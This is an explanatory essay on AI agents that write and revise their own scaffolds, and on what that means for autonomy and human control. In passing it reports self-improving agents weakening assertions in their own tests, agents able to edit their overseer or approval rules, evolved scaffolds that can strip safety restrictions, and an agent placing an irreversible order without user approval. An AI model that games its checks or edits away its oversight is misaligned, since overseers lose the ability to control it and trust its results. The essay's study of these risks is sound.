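# When AI models build their own scaffolds and subagents: what remains of the line between model and deployment

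## Model, scaffold and deployment, and why autonomy was treated as a deployment choice

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps. It takes actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and uses each result to choose the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text that takes in text (often images too) and produces more text. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions it specifies. This split between model and scaffold seems to determine who decides what. A laboratory trains the model, and whoever sets up the scaffold decides how far the agent may act without human involvement. Models can now write some of the scaffold themselves, so it helps to be exact about what the split is and what people have based on it.

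### One model in two settings

A programmer whose tests are failing pastes the error message into a chat window, and the model gives advice and suggests a fix. The fix changes nothing on her computer until she copies it into the file. She runs the tests again, gets a different error and pastes that in. After five or six rounds the tests pass. The model supplied text each time, and she did everything else, including deciding when to stop.

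A developer can connect the same model to a shell, a program that runs typed commands, by writing a short script. The script sends the model the programmer's request, a description of the shell and the format for using it. This time the model outputs a command, such as the one that runs the tests. The script extracts the command, runs it, appends the result to the record so far and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model gives a final answer instead of a command or the script reaches its step limit. This cycle is called the agent loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, calls it the core of every AI agent.

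Both settings use the same weights, the numbers produced by training that fix how the network responds. The settings differ in the script and the access to a shell, both of which people supplied. In a sense the chat window already had a loop, in which the programmer carried things back and forth, and the developer wrote code to do this instead.

That code has to store the record and send it again with each call, because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model alone is not an agent, because an agent needs at least memory to carry state across calls and tools to act with. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks the model Claude to submit receipts from a business trip. Claude can read a receipt without tools, but it needs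 them to file one. With tools, it can work through the receipts in turn, find that a hotel charge exceeds a nightly cap, and stop to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy.

A deployment is the whole setting in which the model runs. It includes the scaffold, the permissions and credentials the agent holds, the networks it can reach and the people watching it. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and grants it that access. The same scaffold can be used in many deployments. Anthropic points out that the data the same agent can reach, and the stakes, differ between a corporate laptop inside a company network and somebody's phone.

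### What is inside a scaffold

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the scaffold into four parts, each of them code that someone can edit:

- Context and state determines what the model receives on each call. This part assembles the instructions, keeps the history, and shortens or hides old results so that a long run still fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.
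- Agent control steers the run. It sets the budget of turns, breaks off repeated failing commands, switches between planning and execution, and hands pieces of work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own task and context.
- The action interface turns the model's output into shell commands, file edits or mouse clicks, usually inside a sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer), and trims the results before they go back.
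- Verification and recovery acts when the model signals that it has finished. It runs tests or other checks and routes any failure back for repair.

The developer's script above has crude versions of the first and third parts, and its step limit is a minimal form of agent control. The script has no verification, so if the model outputs a final answer while the tests still fail, the run ends there. Real scaffolds vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, contrasts mini-SWE-agent, whose scaffold is 100 lines of Python, with Claude Code, a product with its own terminal interface, permission system and plugins.

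Gertler and colleagues divide the same software into eight parts. Their list is more useful in one respect, because it separates the sandbox from the permission rules. The sandbox limits what a process can reach at all, while permission rules limit what the agent may do inside it without asking. An agent can destroy the files in its own workspace even if the sandbox holds, and a strict approval rule does not stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. A deployer who reports only that an agent has "a security layer" has not disclosed which of these failures the agent is open to.

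A compact notation helps with the rest. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ (theta) stands for the weights of the model and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. They break Σ down further into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and add a subscript t to each symbol when it can change over time. The agent's behaviour is then a policy π(a | X; θ, Σ): the probability of taking action a, given the current state of the run X, under those weights and that scaffold. X holds passing things such as an intermediate plan, and the agent normally discards it when the task ends. A change to Σ stays. The programmer's two settings are (θ, Σ₁) and (θ, Σ₂), with one θ. For a frozen model, whose weights do not change while its scaffold does, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding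 Agents*, write (θ, Σₜ), and in their system Σₜ is simply a repository of source code.

Both the model and the scaffold affect what an agent can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of mobile software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding scaffold and 12% in another. The gap was five tasks out of 50, and they caution that the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. In an older result, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, inside a purpose-built scaffold and 6.7% inside a general one. Safety results can also change with the set-up. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI found its models' measured tendency to compromise computer systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production scaffold and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. The figure is preliminary, comes from a single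 evaluation and is OpenAI's own. Still, it would be hard to explain if the weights alone determined how an agent behaves.

Many authors call the scaffold a "harness", and those who use both terms disagree on the difference. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" for the component that runs the loop and "scaffold" for extra software that supplies tools and memory. In *Harness Engineering*, the scaffold is the structural code and the harness is the finished product that contains it. Others distinguish what a developer assembles before a run from the program that executes it. Gertler and colleagues drop this distinction because scaffolds get reassembled while they run. From here on, "scaffold" refers to all of these.

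### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They argue that a developer can choose how autonomous an agent will be even when its capabilities and environment are fixed, and they reject the idea that autonomy simply rises as models get better.

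They show this with an imagined example in which only the user's role changes. The agent always has the same model, which can operate a graphical interface, and the same tools for web browsing, code execution, document writing and control of the interface. It runs on an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The user's five possible roles define the five autonomy levels.

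| Level | User's role | How the work goes | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries, summarises and completes code | Direct everything; no suggestion takes effect without approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and reads reports; the user edits the plan and keeps the data analysis | Take over the agent's work at any moment |
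| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and executes, and asks the user which literature to pursue | Comment, pause the run, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, a key or a sign-off | Approve or refuse; name in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures | Read the activity log; press an emergency off-switch |

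In the argument's main example, an agent that does well on capability benchmarks still has low autonomy if its developer requires it to consult its user before each action. A few lines added to the shell script would enforce this by printing each command and waiting for a yes before running it. θ would not change and the model would be just as good at fixing tests, but the agent could do nothing without a person's approval.

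Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, yet it may be highly autonomous if it processes calculations all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore decide separately which tools an agent has and how often it must involve a person.

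Products treat autonomy roughly as a deployment choice. Reid and colleagues locate the approval checkpoints that govern an agent's autonomy in the software that runs the loop. In Anthropic's applications, the user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Usage data also fit this view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for manual approval of every action by default, and that newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone drove autonomy, one would expect a jump at each release. The data come from one company's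 product with a fast-growing user base, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The same study also indicates that the level of autonomy depends partly on θ, and not only on deployment choices. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and Anthropic trains its models to do this. The company concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy seen in practice.

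How serious this problem is depends on the level of autonomy. If a script stops the loop before every action, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. At level 3, the agent has to recognise when a question is worth the user's time, and at level 4 it may have to recognise when an action is consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the latter as an open problem, since a developer can instruct an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but identifying those actions may be hard. Gertler and colleagues state plainly that such guidance, which is text in the prompt, is not an enforced permission rule, and that a mandatory check has to be outside the model's discretion. The claim that autonomy is a design decision is therefore a good deal weaker where the limit is a request to the model than where code enforces it.

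### What the argument takes for granted

Even in its strongest form, the argument assumes that someone other than the model decides what the scaffold does. How much the user takes part depends on the stops and permissions around the model, and because a developer or deployer sets these, the level of autonomy is their choice. Feng and colleagues had little reason to dwell on this assumption in 2025, but it is already present in the definition, since an agent "designed" to operate in a certain way has a designer, and in the example, where the tools and environment are given before the agent starts.

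*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a clean separation in which the model does all the reasoning while the scaffold executes actions and enforces the sandbox. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the scaffold, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive, how it acts and how its work gets checked. Both descriptions may be right about which component does which job, but they don't settle who wrote the scaffold. Scaffolds consist of code and configuration, which a language model can write.

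This gap made no difference for the first generation of agents. Shah and Kathrotia describe human developers who read through failed runs by hand and then wrote better prompts, interfaces and retry loops. SWE-agent, Claude Code and Codex CLI came out of that work. Because people wrote the scaffold, "the scaffold decides" meant the same as "a person decides". That is no longer true once θ produces part of Σ, and three questions that used to share one obvious answer then need separate answers.

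An approval step that a developer wrote reflects the developer's judgement, but if the model wrote the scaffold, the step is there only because the model included it or because someone required it and checked that it was there.

The five levels describe an agent whose specification stays fixed, and the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need renewal whenever the tools or the environment changed. Gertler and colleagues observe that scaffolds can change between releases, between runs and, where agents edit their own tools and configuration, during a run. A deployer who chooses level 4 has therefore made a definite choice only if the agent stays at level 4.

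Limits that appear on the same settings page might be enforced differently. An agent could change an approval rule stored in a file it can edit, but it can't use a network connection that the deployer never opened. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so when one agent starts another, the approver at level 4 may be a model.

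## How a model writes and revises its own agent loop

The short script that connected the programmer's model to a shell is a text file, and a model that can repair her tests can also edit the script. The edited script may not work any better, so researchers make the editing part of a cycle that tests each change. The agent runs some tasks, and a model works out from the records why runs failed and changes the code. The changed agent has to pass a check, usually on other tasks, before it replaces the old one. The next round starts from the new scaffold.

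### One pass through the cycle

Shah and Kathrotia tried this on a crude scaffold of 142 lines, which ran a frozen Gemini 3.8 Flash for at most 12 turns and accepted any answer as final. The tasks were bug fixes in Python repositories. The researchers used 12 to look for failures and 8 to validate changes, and held out 40 for the final test.

Most runs with this scaffold spent all 12 turns re-reading long files, and the others stopped without changing anything. The diagnosis is based on each run's record of the model's output, the commands and their results. A run can fail because the scaffold got in the way, because the model didn't know enough, or by bad luck, and editing the scaffold helps only in the first case. Under Shah and Kathrotia's test, the scaffold is to blame if the model's reasoning named the right fix but the edit tool rejected its format. If every tool call worked but every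 retry still got the logic wrong, the diagnosis should end without a proposed scaffold change. A single failed run rarely shows which cause was responsible, so most systems group many failures by error message, or compare a passing and a failing run of the same task.

Next, a model uses the diagnosis to revise the loop. It could add a rule to the prompt, which Shah and Kathrotia also tested. The opening rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On the 20 held-out tasks from a second repository, unverified finishes rose from 3 runs to 6. Code that blocked the run from ending in those cases reduced them to zero.

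They then validated changes to the four parts of the scaffold one at a time. Three passed. One shortened old results, another showed files in windows and rejected empty finishes, and a third required that edited files compile and that a test has run. The fourth change raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. It did well on the tasks that had prompted it, but it failed validation because it lowered the score on the validation tasks and exceeded a cap on tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The adopted scaffold solved 16 of the 40 held-out tasks, compared with 2 for the original.

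Rewriting all four parts at once without validation produced a scaffold that solved 17 of the 40 tasks. A difference of one task means very little, but the unvalidated scaffold used nearly ten times as many tokens per task, so in this case validation mainly reduced token use.

### The optimisation problem

Shah and Kathrotia write the search for a better scaffold as

maximise over h ∈ H: E[R_x(τ)], with x ~ D and τ ~ P(· | x; M_θ, h)

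subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B_tok and G_val(h, h₀) = 1

The scaffold is h, called Σ earlier, and H is the set of scaffolds the search may consider. M_θ is the model with its weights θ frozen. A task x comes from D, the distribution of tasks the agent is meant to handle. Running the model in scaffold h on that task produces a trajectory τ, the full record of one run, and P gives the probability of each trajectory. The grader R_x returns 1 if the run solved the task and 0 otherwise, so E[R_x(τ)] is the expected share of tasks solved.

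The second line holds the constraints. C(τ) is the number of tokens a run uses, and B_tok is the limit on its average. G_val equals 1 only if the modified code runs and the new scaffold does no worse than the starting one, h₀, on the validation tasks. That condition matters because the search uses only a dozen or so sample tasks, not D, and a scaffold full of tricks for those tasks would score well on them and badly elsewhere.

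Whoever rewrites the scaffold chooses h, while people choose the tasks, the grader, the token cap and the validation rule. This division holds only while the agent can't write to the grader, since making the grader more lenient raises the expected reward E[R_x(τ)] just as surely as improving the agent does. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened the assertions in their own tests when they could edit the test files.

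### Who does the rewriting

In the experiment above, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the working model, but another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote the changes to its scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia think an outside optimiser like this is essential when the working model is small or specialised. The resulting scaffold is machine-written, but the agent that runs in it did not help write it and does not need write access to any part of it.

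The working model can also write changes to its own scaffold, as in *Self-Harness* (2026). An evaluation system runs the current scaffold and groups the failures. The same fixed model then uses this evidence to write several small edits, each aimed at one cause of failure. Regression tests on held-out tasks and an explicit rule determine which edits are kept. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, examined the public code and found that the model outputs a structured plan, which a separate program applies to the scaffold. The model therefore writes the changes but does not control the grouping of failures, the tests, the acceptance rule or the overall control architecture.

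Revision becomes more complicated when the agent that edits the scaffold also runs on it, because its edits can change how it makes later ones. A better file-editing tool helps the agent with both its tasks and the next round of edits, and a bad change can make it worse at both.

### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that revises itself is older than language models. In their survey, Ren and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel Machine (2003) is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change raises its expected utility. Systems built on language models don't require a proof and mostly test the change instead.

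Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) used a language model to improve both code for small algorithmic problems and the code of the improver itself. Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent (2024) used special tools to read and adjust parts of its own logic while it ran, and was tested on mathematics and language understanding. According to *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), neither was a full coding agent that could take on arbitrary software work.

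Their own system was. In each round it runs the current agent on a set of benchmarks and files the result in an archive. The best agent so far then studies the archive, picks an improvement and implements it, which produces the next agent. "Best" has a formula:

U = 0.5 · p_score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, p_cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, p_time/300 s))

where p_score is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, p_cost the cost in dollars and p_time the time taken. A timeout halves the result. An agent that solved half its problems at $2 and two minutes each would get 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. Half of the utility is therefore about being cheap and quick.

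Over 15 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, the agent's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) rose unevenly from 17% to 51%. It was 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote itself tools for editing parts of them. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a piece of code defines a name. Robeyns and colleagues admit that their five-minute limit lowered the starting score and that much of the early gain came from faster, cheaper editing, so the 36-point gain by round 14 partly reflects how slow the first version was.

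This agent began with subagents and an overseer, a second model process that checked on the run every 30 seconds and could cancel it. The agent could revise both the subagents and the overseer, and two of the four benchmarks were part of its own codebase. It could not change the weights or choose which agent continued, since the formula determined that. Robeyns and colleagues also rely on people watching through a web interface.

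Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaced this single line of descent with a branching one. It keeps an archive of agents and chooses parents only partly by benchmark score, so a mediocre agent can still have useful descendants. Each parent can edit the shared code used both for tasks and for further edits. Shah and Kathrotia report that the edits produced peer-review steps and more precise editing tools, and that the search needs a strict sandbox to keep it from breaking itself. They class the system as a model editing its own scaffold. According to Xu's comparison, different models propose edits and solve tasks, in which case the "self" in self-improvement would refer only to the shared code.

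Ren and colleagues, in their paper on evaluation-free self-improvement, reran the method with one model in both roles. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on the 60 tasks used to guide the search, but fell slightly on two other coding benchmarks, from 64.0% to 63.3% and 62.7%. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, in a single run, the score on one of those two benchmarks rose by 6 points. Selecting by score may therefore produce gains that are largely limited to the tasks used for selection.

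### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 49-line seed

Xu's own study goes further than these by letting a frozen model build its scaffold from almost nothing. The seed was a 49-line Python file with a prompt of a few sentences, a tool for running shell commands, and an agent loop that stopped as soon as a reply contained no command. The seed did not limit output length or command duration, shorten the history, or recover from errors.

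In each of the first five iterations, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks: terminal engineering, simulated phone apps, questions about US Treasury documents, customer service at a bank, and repairs to code repositories. A fresh session of the same model, running on the same scaffold, then received the source code, the complete records with the grader's output, and notes from earlier rounds. It was told to improve the scaffold so that the scaffold would do well on unseen tasks. No other program sorted the failures first, and the model could change, add or delete any file in the scaffold. Two more iterations used a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, with some old tasks mixed in.

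Xu capped the number of lines each round could add, because in trial runs without a cap the code had filled up with patterns that fitted only individual tasks. The first of three runs went like this:

| Version | Lines of code | New lines allowed | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 49 | – | Prompt, shell tool, basic loop |
| Iteration 1 | 279 | 500 | Truncation of long outputs, time limits on commands, shortening of the history, direct access to the task's own tools, image viewing |
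| Iteration 2 | 343 | 441 | Check before finishing, cap on image size |
| Iteration 3 | 394 | 300 | Independent review in a fresh context |
| Iteration 4 | 414 | 159 | Detection of the end of a conversation, checks on image formats |
| Iteration 5 | 430 | 100 | Some task-specific rules, a review that starts with unchecked requirements |
| Iteration 6 | 486 | 200 | Budget for viewing images, time cap on the review |
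| Iteration 7 | 524 | 100 | Delivery deadlines for visual tasks, a rule that ends the task after certain tool calls |

Most of this is routine engineering. With the seed, one broad search could print millions of characters, all of which went into the history, so the next request exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The check before finishing exists because the seed treated any reply without a command as the end, even if the model had only written its answer in the reply and never saved it to the required file.

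The model wrote in its notes that a second look in the same conversation tends to repeat the first line of thought. So for tasks without a user to talk to, the scaffold starts the independent review by clearing the conversation and giving the model only the original task and the files. On one Treasury question, the model had calculated 42,587 million euros from a 2001 bulletin. During the review, it went back to the sources, found that a later issue had revised two of the figures, and changed its answer to 44,174 million, which was correct.

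Xu scored only three versions on held-out tasks (the seed, iteration 5 and iteration 7), so we can't tell how much each addition contributed. On the five original benchmarks, the average rose from 55.7% for the seed to 60.6% at iteration 5 (the mean of three runs, all within a point of each other), roughly level with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. On five benchmarks not used in the revisions, it rose from 58.5% to 70.9%. Nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the seed kept failing to handle long search results and the score rose from 34% to 90%.

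With the new scaffold, this model improved almost entirely by finishing runs that used to crash or time out. On the original benchmarks, crashes fell from 7.0% of runs to 1.8% and timeouts from 3.8% to 0.7%, while wrong answers rose a little, from 33.5% to 36.9%. The pattern didn't hold for GLM-5.3, a model from another developer, where more than half of the gain came from runs that had previously ended in a wrong answer.

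Iteration 7 scored 10.4 points higher than iteration 5 on the 34 Claw-Eval tasks with images or video, but the average on the five original benchmarks fell from 60.7% to 58.0%, mainly because of one new rule. The model had read a record in which an agent sent the user a question, got no reply, and placed an order that it couldn't undo. According to the message tool's description, a successful call ends the agent's turn, so the model made the scaffold end the whole task after such a call. But one category of phone-app tasks, which was absent from the batch the model had read, requires more work after the first message. Iteration 5 had solved 8 of the 20 tasks in that category, and iteration 7 solved none.

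A weaker model did much worse with the same freedom. GPT-5.6 Luna also added code to shorten the history, but its version could delete the user's requests. Runs then took longer because the model kept looking for information that was gone. Luna misdiagnosed this as pointless repetition, which made further cuts look reasonable, and over three iterations it reduced the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its average score fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. A comparison with the previous version's score would probably have revealed the mistake, but Xu's method doesn't include one.

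The scaffold runs inside a fixed frame. An execution interface, which the model can't edit, records everything and offers two functions, one that calls the model and one that runs a command in the task environment. Before a new version takes over, a program checks that the changes touch only the scaffold and stay within the line budget, and that the scaffold completes a trial run with a stand-in for the model. If an update fails these checks, or the session crashes, the current scaffold runs a repair session. If that fails too, an earlier version runs the repair, since a broken loop may not be able to fix itself.

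The grader also stays outside. In the evaluations, the reference answers enter the environment only after the agent has finished, and a script scans the records for cheating. The seed's prompt contained a rule against cheating, but the model could rewrite the file it was in. Xu also put a similar rule at the end of every task description, which the model could not rewrite. Xu warns that the method could remove safety restrictions written into the scaffold, and recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

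### Accepting changes without a score

ELITE, the system that Ren and colleagues built for their evaluation-free method, is evidence that a model can revise its scaffold sensibly without anybody grading the results, despite Luna's decline. Each generation proceeds without task scores. The model writes seven separate changes to the same parent, reviews summaries of those that pass some basic checks, inspects a few of the implementations in full, works out which mechanisms fit together, and rewrites the compatible ones as a single new version. In one case it combined a change that let the agent read complete outputs with another that reported whether a command had failed.

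With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the score on the 60 tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%, a point behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved on the other two benchmarks, from 64.0% to 73.3% and 69.3%. So reading code carefully can achieve much of what scoring does, at least for a coding agent, which specialises in the kind of material it is revising.

The basic checks are the only outside judgement left in the loop. Fixed scripts test that a new version compiles, keeps the required interfaces, stays within the permitted files and can complete a basic run. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the 62.7% of the agent ELITE started from.

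### Tools written during a task

In the examples so far, the scaffold changed between batches of tasks, but a model can also extend it during a task. Xia and colleagues' Live-SWE-agent (2025), as Xu describes it, starts with only a shell tool and writes more tools while it solves the task. In Xu's own runs, GLM-5.3 did something similar without anyone arranging it. While working on a bank customer's request with only the seed's shell, it wrote a small client program to call the bank's tools.

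A tool written this way may disappear when the task ends, in which case no lasting part of Σ has changed. During the run, though, the model has built part of its own action interface and used it without the held-out tests that an edit in *Self-Harness* has to pass. If every new tool runs through the shell, it can still reach only what the shell could already reach, but that may be nearly everything if the shell has broad permissions.

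### Models trained to write scaffolds

In all these systems the weights stay fixed, and the model relies on whatever skill it already had at writing scaffolds. Ornith 1.0, released in June 2026, was trained directly to write them. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, describes it as the first model release from a group named DeepReinforce, with open weights under the permissive MIT licence. The developer's model card, ornith-ai's *Ornith 1.0 397B FP8*, lists four sizes, from 9 to 397 billion parameters, all made by further training two existing open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

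The training jointly optimises the scaffold that the model writes for a task and the solution attempt that follows from it. A scaffold that leads to better solutions should become more likely the next time. The successor, Ornith 1.5, also generates its own training tasks. The model card *Ornith 1.5 35B* contrasts this approach with the earlier practice of using a fixed set of human-curated tasks and manually designed scaffolds. According to *Ornith 1.5 397B*, the largest version scores 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 56.0 on DeepSWE, against 85.0 and 59.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the self-written scaffolds from that of the rest of the training.

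During training, the developer designs the rewards for tasks, scaffolds and solutions. With version 1.5, that design is a larger share of what remains outside the model, because people no longer pick all the tasks. In use, the model seems to write a structured plan for the scaffold the user already runs, so the plan would still run inside the user's own loop, with the user's tools and permissions. But the ability to write scaffolds now comes with the weights, so a deployer who installs such a model gets part of Σ from θ on every task without having set up a revision cycle.

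## How good self-built scaffolds are

How much a model can gain by writing its own scaffold depends on how much scaffolds affect performance. Published measurements seem to conflict, with the scaffold hardly mattering in some and mattering more than the model in others. Most of the conflict goes away if one separates the share of tasks an agent solves from the cost of solving them.

### What a change of scaffold does

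Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models (Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5) in three open-source coding scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). Each of the six pairings attempted the same 50 command-line tasks with nearly the same instructions and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. Changing the scaffold moved the pass rate by at most 2 percentage points with Qwen and at most 8 with MiniMax. Each task counts for 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for every gap but the largest.

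Token use differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many, and the ratio was about the same with MiniMax. The two scaffolds took similar numbers of turns, so the difference comes mostly from how much text they send to the model each turn. Some of it may come from accounting, since each scaffold reports its own token count, and Vats and Golev list this among the likely causes. But it would take a very large accounting error to explain a gap of that size. Providers also tend to charge less for cached text, so the bills would probably differ by less than a factor of 40.

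Each scaffold also tended to fail in a particular way, whichever model it ran. Goose usually stopped when it got stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. A deployer who picks a scaffold on pass rate alone therefore also unknowingly picks which kind of failure somebody will have to catch.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report what looks like a much stronger result. Their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, typically in one general-purpose scaffold and one specialised scaffold. In a regression, price and benchmark together explained about half of the variation in accuracy (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffold to the regression explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases,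 a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose two scaffolds each solve half of their tasks, one for $1 per task and the other for $40. Their pass rates are the same, but a regression that holds price fixed would show a large difference, because an agent that spends $40 should solve more than one that spends $1. The studies also compared different kinds of scaffolds. Vats and Golev chose three mature products, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with a single general one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a different baseline would have changed their results, and they call their analysis, which they had Claude run, a first pass.

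I don't think there is a general ratio between the effects of scaffold and model, and other comparisons support this. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of command-line tasks), found that choosing the best scaffold gained about as much as choosing the best model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis in which models differed more than scaffolds, and a lean scaffold kept its accuracy at lower cost. The ratio depends heavily on how bad the worst scaffold in the comparison is. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that structured tools and task-specific subagents helped software agents, but compressing the context and adding general-purpose subagents could hurt them. A model that writes its own scaffold can therefore save a lot of money, but it can also reduce performance by adding parts that most products have.

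### Building a scaffold from a stub

*HarnessDev* (Wu et al., 2026) tested whether a model can build a whole scaffold. Each of six models started with a few sample cases and a stub that could parse model output and register tools. The stub had no agent loop, state or checks, and it scored zero on every benchmark. Each model built a complete scaffold three times in each area. Wu and colleagues then ran the scaffolds on 2,207 tasks, which they had kept hidden during development.

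The strongest builder was Claude Opus 4.8. Daniel Vaughan's summary of *HarnessDev* gives these scores for scaffolds that Opus both wrote and ran in:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Opus 4.8's scaffold | Human-built reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro | Repairs to code repositories | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Writing | 84.6 | 83.7 |
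| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions (share of medals) | 32.9 | 24.0 |

Opus scored 67.8 overall, compared with 86.2 for the human-built reference scaffolds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were next at about 55, and Seed 2.0 Pro was lowest at 22.8. The overall comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The human score equals the mean of the four benchmarks other than MLE-bench, so it seems to exclude the benchmark where Opus had its clearest lead. Whether a model beats a human-built scaffold also depends on which scaffold the researchers selected.

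The generated coding scaffolds were large, with a median of about 17,000 added lines. But only one of the 18 saved its progress at regular intervals, which a scaffold needs to do to recover when a long run is interrupted.

Wu and colleagues also ran every scaffold with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus's SWE-Pro scaffold fell from 69.3% to 33.0%, while Qwen 3.7 Max's BrowseComp scaffold rose from 32.3% to 49.9%. A scaffold's score therefore depends on both the scaffold and the model running in it. Vaughan reads the Opus drop as a sign that self-evaluation inflates scores, but that goes too far, because the swap also changes which model does the coding.

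In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the software itself rather than how well an agent performs in it. They merged the user documentation of twelve coding agents into one specification covering tools, commands, memory, permission modes and exit codes. Nineteen models each received this specification and a skeleton of about 70 lines, and built three complete scaffolds. A typical scaffold had about 16,000 lines in 30 files.

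Ge and colleagues tested each scaffold with a mock model, a script that always gives the same replies, so that a live model's mistakes wouldn't be mixed with the scaffold's. They checked the requests the scaffold sent, the files it changed, its output and its exit code. In one test, the script requests a file through a link that points outside the permitted workspace, and the scaffold fails if the file's contents appear. A scaffold with a broken file reader would also reveal nothing, so control tests check that the feature being tested ran.

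GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model newer than any in *HarnessDev*, passed 53.05% of the 328 tests, and the weakest model passed 27.44%. Ge and colleagues drew many of the tests from about 21,000 problem reports from users of mature products, and they aimed for tests that separate one implementation from another, so Astra's score doesn't mean that half of its scaffold was missing. The failures clustered where a function that several modules have to respect was spread across those modules, and the better scaffolds tended to keep such functions in fewer places. This is a problem when the function is a permission rule, because a rule that one tool enforces and another ignores doesn't protect much.

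### Improving a scaffold with feedback

Building a scaffold in one go is harder than building one with repeated feedback. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine models improve a scaffold that has only a shell and a way to submit an answer. Every model edited a scaffold for the same fixed working model, so the results compare skill at writing scaffolds, not skill at the tasks. While editing, a model could request scores and full records on 160 visible tasks. The researchers then froze its scaffold and ran it on 448 other tasks.

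| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Written by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

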